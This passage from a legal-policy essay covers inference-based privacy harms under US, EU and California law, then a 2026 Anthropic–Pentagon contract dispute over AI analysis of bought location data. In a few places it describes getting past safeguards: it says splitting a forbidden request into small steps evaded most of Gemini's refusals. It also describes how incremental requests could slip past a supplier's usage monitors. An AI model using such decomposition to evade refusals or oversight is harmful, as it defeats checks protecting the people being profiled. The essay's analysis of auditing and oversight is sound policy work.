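Closing the remaining gap would require a shared register of small sales, so that the fiftieth seller could learn about the other 49. The register would be expensive and would itself be useful to a spy. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court avoided a similar problem by refusing to set a minimum number of hours. The Department could have avoided the gap by setting every threshold at zero, but the rule would then have covered even the smallest commercial transfers.

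The rule's remaining duties took effect in October 2025. They include annual independent audits for companies that use the exceptions for hiring, investment and services. White & Case (2026) describes enforcement as active.

### Conclusions and models outside the rule

The rule covers the data used to make an inference but generally not the inference itself. When asked about a hotel record that suggests someone is interested in business travel, the Department of Justice said that the record may be financial data, but that bulk sensitive data does not include "inferences on their own".

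How this applies to health data is less clear. The regulation defines health data as information that "indicates, reveals, or describes" a person's condition. A list of people whom a model classifies as likely diabetics could fit that definition, but the Department's answer suggests that it would not count.

The regulation forbids licensing a chatbot to a Chinese parent company if the chatbot was trained on Americans' bulk health data and can reproduce it when prompted. But the Department of Justice says that licensing a classifier does not break the rule if the classifier can't reveal its training data. So a company could train a model on millions of American medical records to recognise illness from shopping habits, then license it to a buyer who is forbidden to purchase the records. The buyer could then infer the same kind of fact about other people without seeing any patient's records.

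### A partner's name

European law considers whether someone could infer a protected fact from data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation needs a legal basis to use any personal data, and to use these categories it must also qualify for one of a short list of exceptions.

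Case C-184/20 tested whether the extra protection covers data that only hints at such a trait. Lithuania required heads of bodies that received public money to declare their interests, and published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* reports that the authorities penalised one of them, known as OT, for failing to file. The declaration had to name any spouse or partner, and Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that this name could reveal the sexual orientation of the person filing.

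In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the test as whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" about a person. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court thought a narrower reading would protect some kinds of sensitive data more than others and would not fit the GDPR as a whole.

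This test sets no minimum amount of data, and one name is enough because readers supply the rest from general knowledge. The inference does not have to be certain either. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the same court held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying for someone else.

The Department of Justice answered a similar question differently. Its draft definition covered health information that "relates to" a person's condition. After a commenter pointed out that this could include buying tissues at a supermarket, the Department narrowed the wording. It kept payments for care in the definition because a bill from a cancer clinic can reveal the illness.

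### Data that is personal for one holder and not another

The GDPR protects only personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified. Whether a file qualifies may depend on who holds it. *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. The Board replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could match the codes to names.

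The EU's data protection supervisor said the Board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The Court of Justice agreed that comments are information about their authors. But it held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. For a recipient like Deloitte, the data is personal only if the recipient has means of identifying the authors that it is reasonably likely to use. The Board's duty to inform people depended instead on whether the Board itself could identify the authors when it collected the comments. Because it could, it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive the comments.

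Under the ruling, whether a file counts as personal data depends partly on the auxiliary information available to its holder. This is more accurate than calling a file anonymous regardless of who holds it, but a file's legal status can change while its contents stay the same. If Deloitte had later obtained a list of the bank's creditors with details that matched the comments, the comments might have become personal data for Deloitte. The American rule avoids this uncertainty by covering the coded file from the start.

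In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. A leaked draft would also have limited the special categories to data that directly reveals a trait. That would have reversed the ruling in C-184/20, but the Commission dropped the change before publication.

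In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the law. The clause on later recipients is the weakest part because it would let an organisation treat a file as harmless while passing it to someone able to identify the people in it. The proposal needed approval from both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

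### Inferences as personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal data to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes, abilities or similar characteristics. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, advised that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences. He said this applies even if the business made the inferences itself, and even if it drew them from public records that the act doesn't cover. The business doesn't have to reveal the algorithm it used, according to his opinion.

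Whether an inference creates a profile depends on its purpose. In Bonta's example, a business that works out someone's full postal code only to deliver a parcel has not created a profile. A right to see an inference is also weaker than a right to prevent it. The act's right of deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, but arguably not information that the business inferred.

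The case of Priya, whose office AI assistant guessed that she was having chemotherapy, shows how the laws differ. The American bulk-data rule would not apply, because no data left the country. In California she could ask to see the guess if her employer had saved it in a profile, but perhaps not if it had appeared only once, in an answer to her manager. In Europe the guess would be health data, and her leave dates and taxi receipt might count as health data too.

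### If everything is sensitive

The main objection to the European approach rests on that last possibility. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that if data counts as sensitive whenever someone could infer a sensitive trait from it, nearly all personal data is sensitive and most organisations are already breaking the law. Every employer keeps leave dates, for example, and few could function if they had to treat each one as a medical record.

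A stricter standard of proof doesn't solve the problem, because purchases that each reveal little can reveal much more together. Suppose 5% of shoppers have a certain illness, and those who have it are four times as likely as others to buy a particular product. By Bayes' rule, one such purchase raises the chance that a shopper is ill from 5% to about 17%. A court could reasonably say that this reveals little. But buying three such products raises the chance to about 77%, if the purchases are otherwise independent.

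A law that tests each purchase separately would miss what the three could reveal together. If it tested combinations instead, it would have to cover all three purchases and almost everything else in the shop. The mosaic theory was too broad in the same way when American agencies used it to justify secrecy.

For single items, the Court of Justice can rightly answer that a partner's name is much stronger evidence than a box of tissues, and that judges can tell clear cases from remote ones. But this gives a company little guidance on a database of purchases, because what the purchases reveal depends on which model someone later runs on them.

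California's act partly addresses this problem. It lets people limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but exempts information that the business collects or uses without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. A shop can therefore keep its sales records without treating them all as medical data, and takes on the extra duty only when it starts looking for illness. But outsiders can't easily tell what a business's purpose is, and a general-purpose assistant may infer an illness without being asked.

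### Reasonable inferences and harmful uses

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, proposed a more demanding rule in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). It would apply to high-risk inferences: those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
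- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person affected could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt thought this was necessary because European courts had given people little power over assessments made about them, as opposed to the facts they had supplied.

Priya's employer would fail all three requirements. A taxi receipt is a poor basis for a diagnosis, an illness is a poor reason to deny someone a project, and the same pattern could equally come from a daughter taking her father to hospital. The second requirement matters most, because it would protect her even if her employer guessed correctly. The proposal suits lenders and insurers, which run the same model on thousands of people and can justify it in advance. It is harder to apply to an assistant that makes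 a new inference in each conversation.

Solove would give up the categories. He argues that nobody can tell from the data alone what protection it needs, since harmless-looking data can do great damage and sensitive data can be put to good use. He would have the law set protections in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring the data. On this view, the employer may keep the receipts but does wrong by using them to pass Priya over. The same approach would also apply to an insurer that charged everyone in a postal code more because of the area's rate of heart disease.

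Regulators would then have to judge harm case by case, which takes longer than checking a list and may come too late to help someone who never learns why she lost a project. Restrictions on use also work only on organisations that a regulator can inspect and punish. No American agency can check what a foreign intelligence service does with a file of soldiers' movements. That is a good reason to limit sales to such buyers, even if the thresholds are crude, but it applies much less to domestic employers or insurers.

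### Auditing what a model can infer

Ogbogu's student essay *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (2026) proposes regulating AI models' ability to infer sensitive facts. Companies that deploy large models would have to audit how well the models infer health, politics, finances and other sensitive traits from ordinary interactions. They would also publish impact assessments, subject to independent review. Ogbogu thinks rights to see, correct or delete records do not help much when a model can produce a sensitive fact on demand without having stored it.

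King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, also want limits on what models may output. They find that neither the EU nor the United States has comprehensive rules that could meaningfully change how developers behave.

An audit would provide evidence that the other approaches don't, but the essay doesn't specify what result would count as a pass. Inferring that a commuter is in Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn takes only ordinary knowledge of geography, so nearly every capable model would fail a test that required it to be unable to infer location.

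The result would also depend largely on which posts the test used, because models do much worse on posts that nobody has selected for their clues. A company could test its model on unselected posts and report that the model was safe.

Auditors would learn more by testing the finished product with its search tools and memory, and comparing its guesses with guesses based on population averages. They should also split a forbidden request into small steps, a method that got past most of Gemini's refusals in Chen's tests. The results would reveal little about what information the model contains, but a regulator could use them to require a fix to the product without deciding which data is sensitive.

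## The Pentagon dispute over AI analysis of Americans' data

The rule that bars American data brokers from selling bulk location records to China still allows them to sell the same records to American agencies. Those agencies have bought such data without warrants for years, reasoning that anything the public can buy counts as public information. In early 2026 the practice became a central issue in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's Claude models.

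### Buying location data without a warrant

ODNI (2022), a report by outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains how agencies justify these purchases. The office released a partly declassified version in June 2023 after a freedom-of-information request (EPIC, *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases*, 2023). The rules for the CIA and military intelligence define public information to include whatever the public can get "by subscription or purchase". Agencies may generally collect it for an authorised purpose, and the CIA's rules class this among the least intrusive methods. The advisers concluded that the rules "essentially encouraged" agencies to buy data instead of getting information in other ways.

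The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) paid another agency to buy phone location data from around the world. It moved the points inside the United States into a separate database, which its staff could search only with approval from its lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. They received approval five times in two and a half years. In January 2021 the DIA told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence.

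The advisers took no position on that view but suggested arguments that might support it. People may lose their privacy rights in some data once a company holds it. Intelligence work may follow different rules from police work. Or the seller may be able to consent to the sale on its own, much as one housemate can let the police into a shared home. *Chatrie* weakens the first argument for location data, because the Supreme Court protected two hours of a phone's movements even though Google held the records. But the police had compelled Google to hand them over, so the case leaves open whether a willing seller makes a difference. It also leaves open whether intelligence agencies need a warrant when police would.

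The advisers were more worried about what agencies could learn by combining purchases. They cited the New York Times, which had obtained 50 billion location points from more than 12 million phones. With help from public information, its reporters identified people in some of the data within minutes. They also tracked President Trump through the phone of someone in his Secret Service detail. The advisers observed that the government could never have forced people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had produced the same result without its involvement.

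They recommended that agencies write stricter rules for sensitive data and catalogue what they buy, since earlier attempts to compile a catalogue from purchasing records had failed. In May 2024, ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data "often perceived as not especially sensitive on its own" can threaten privacy in the aggregate, and issued a framework for handling sensitive purchases. The framework doesn't require a warrant. In April 2024, the House had passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Two years later, in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) was still urging Congress to act before it renewed a major foreign surveillance law.

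### "All lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from emails and sworn statements. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

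In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the company that its limits were "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that a promise to obey the law would not rule out domestic surveillance, because American law permits it.

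Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February. He argued against surveillance on the grounds that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Judge Ginsburg had reasoned similarly about 28 days of car trips, but Amodei was asking for a contract term rather than a constitutional rule.

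Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But buying and analysing commercial data might not legally count as surveillance, so both men could have been right.

Reports of the last talks suggest that the disagreement was about this kind of data. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, citing the New York Times, says that Michael pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data such as location and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material gathered under the foreign surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise on commercial data. In a memo quoted by Dataconomy, Amodei said the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the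 company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is only Amodei's account, but it is consistent with Michael's reported demand.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, which led to two court cases.

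### The two rulings

The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. The 2010 law at issue there concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, so the government argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

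The judge held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also held that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond and gone beyond the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon had praised Anthropic and given it a high security clearance while the same restrictions were in force. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

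On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continued use of Claude. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explain that the majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. The same court had deferred similarly to the CIA in *Halperin*, accepting a plausible account of how a lawyer's fees might expose an operation.

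The two courts also seem to have disagreed about the cause of the dispute. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it attributed the designation to a refusal by Anthropic, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The California judge thought the company's public statements had provoked it. This matters because the government has much more freedom to drop a supplier over contract terms than over the supplier's opinions.

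On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the panel's decision stands, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law despite the ruling in California.

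The two courts ruled on what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that won't help it use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans, but neither decided whether the Pentagon may do that analysis.

### Elected officials or suppliers

The government argues that a company should not be able to forbid what the law allows. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and if Congress thinks data purchases are dangerous, it can ban them. Private limits could also disrupt an operation. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's proposal would have required the Pentagon to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Foreign intelligence services can also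 buy much of the same data, which is why American agencies told the 2022 advisers that losing access would put them at a significant disadvantage.

Anthropic replies that the law allows this analysis only because nobody could do it easily when the rules were written. David Bader, a computer scientist, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be "computationally impractical". The advisers had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier, with no contract at stake, when they wrote that public availability was no longer a good sign that information was harmless. A supplier can also refuse a sale without claiming any authority over the military. Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms,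 and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

These arguments are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed its right to do, but a much weaker reason to exclude Anthropic as a security threat. Anthropic's argument justifies refusing the work, but a refusal doesn't close the gap in the law because it binds only the company that makes it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

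### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes the main clauses. The first version allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that this version did not explicitly prohibit collecting publicly available information, which under the intelligence agencies' rules includes purchased data.

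After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March. Under it, nobody may intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet formally signed the changes.

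On paper, OpenAI got much of what Anthropic had asked for. Critics doubt that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave much protection. EFF points out that the government has long described the Americans caught up in its foreign surveillance programmes as incidental. The same argument could apply to bought data. The DIA bought records from the whole world and separated out the American ones afterwards, so it could say it had not deliberately collected information on Americans. Looking up one American's phone would be deliberate, but a search of the whole file for unusual patterns would be harder to classify.

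Some of OpenAI's reassurances were overstated. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Katrina Mulligan, who heads the company's national security partnerships, as saying that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to collect or analyse bulk data on Americans. That is hard to reconcile with the DIA's letter to Congress, which defended buying such data without a warrant.

### Definition, sight and remedy

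A use restriction works only if it defines what it forbids, someone can see how the customer uses the model, and there is a remedy for a breach. The two companies' terms differ on all three points.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Mass surveillance of Americans | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased data |
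| What the supplier can see | No access to the Pentagon's prompts | OpenAI runs classifiers on its own cloud service, and its cleared staff assist |
| What it can do about a breach | Rely on the contract, since it can't shut off a deployed model | Update the classifiers or end the contract |

Suppose an agency buys location data on 50,000 phones near a naval base, most of them belonging to Americans, and asks a model to look for foreign agents. A ban on analysing bulk purchased data, like the one Anthropic reportedly refused to delete, would prohibit this whatever the agency's reasons. It would also prohibit a study of how people left the area before a hurricane, though the advisers considered research of that kind a good use of purchased data. OpenAI's wording would allow the hurricane study, but it might also allow the search for agents, because the agency could say that it was not trying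 to track Americans. A ban defined by the type of data is easier to check than one defined by purpose, but it blocks more useful work.

OpenAI might not be able to detect a breach from the prompts alone, because an agency could build a profile in small steps, as Chen's agent did to get past Gemini's refusals. OpenAI's classifiers would have to track a whole task, perhaps over several days, and take into account which records the agency had bought.

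Better oversight also gives the supplier more power over the customer. In its memo, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, but Anthropic could not. OpenAI says it keeps "full control" over its safety systems and can update them during the contract, so it has more power to interfere than Anthropic did. This makes the Pentagon's stated fear look selective, but a government that really feared interference would have some reason to resist effective monitoring. An independent inspector with a security clearance could review the logs without being able to change the model.

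The remedies are the weakest part of both arrangements. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would then lose a major customer, and any profiles the Pentagon had already made would remain. A supplier may also hesitate to complain after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In its petition, Anthropic warns that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The people in the profiles are not parties to the contract and would probably never learn about a breach.

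The DIA's old procedure for American location data was in some ways a better restriction than either contract. It applied to a clearly defined set of records, and three sets of officials had to approve each use, so the agency could tell Congress exactly how often it had used them. But all of those officials worked for the DIA, and the agency didn't need a court's approval to search the data.
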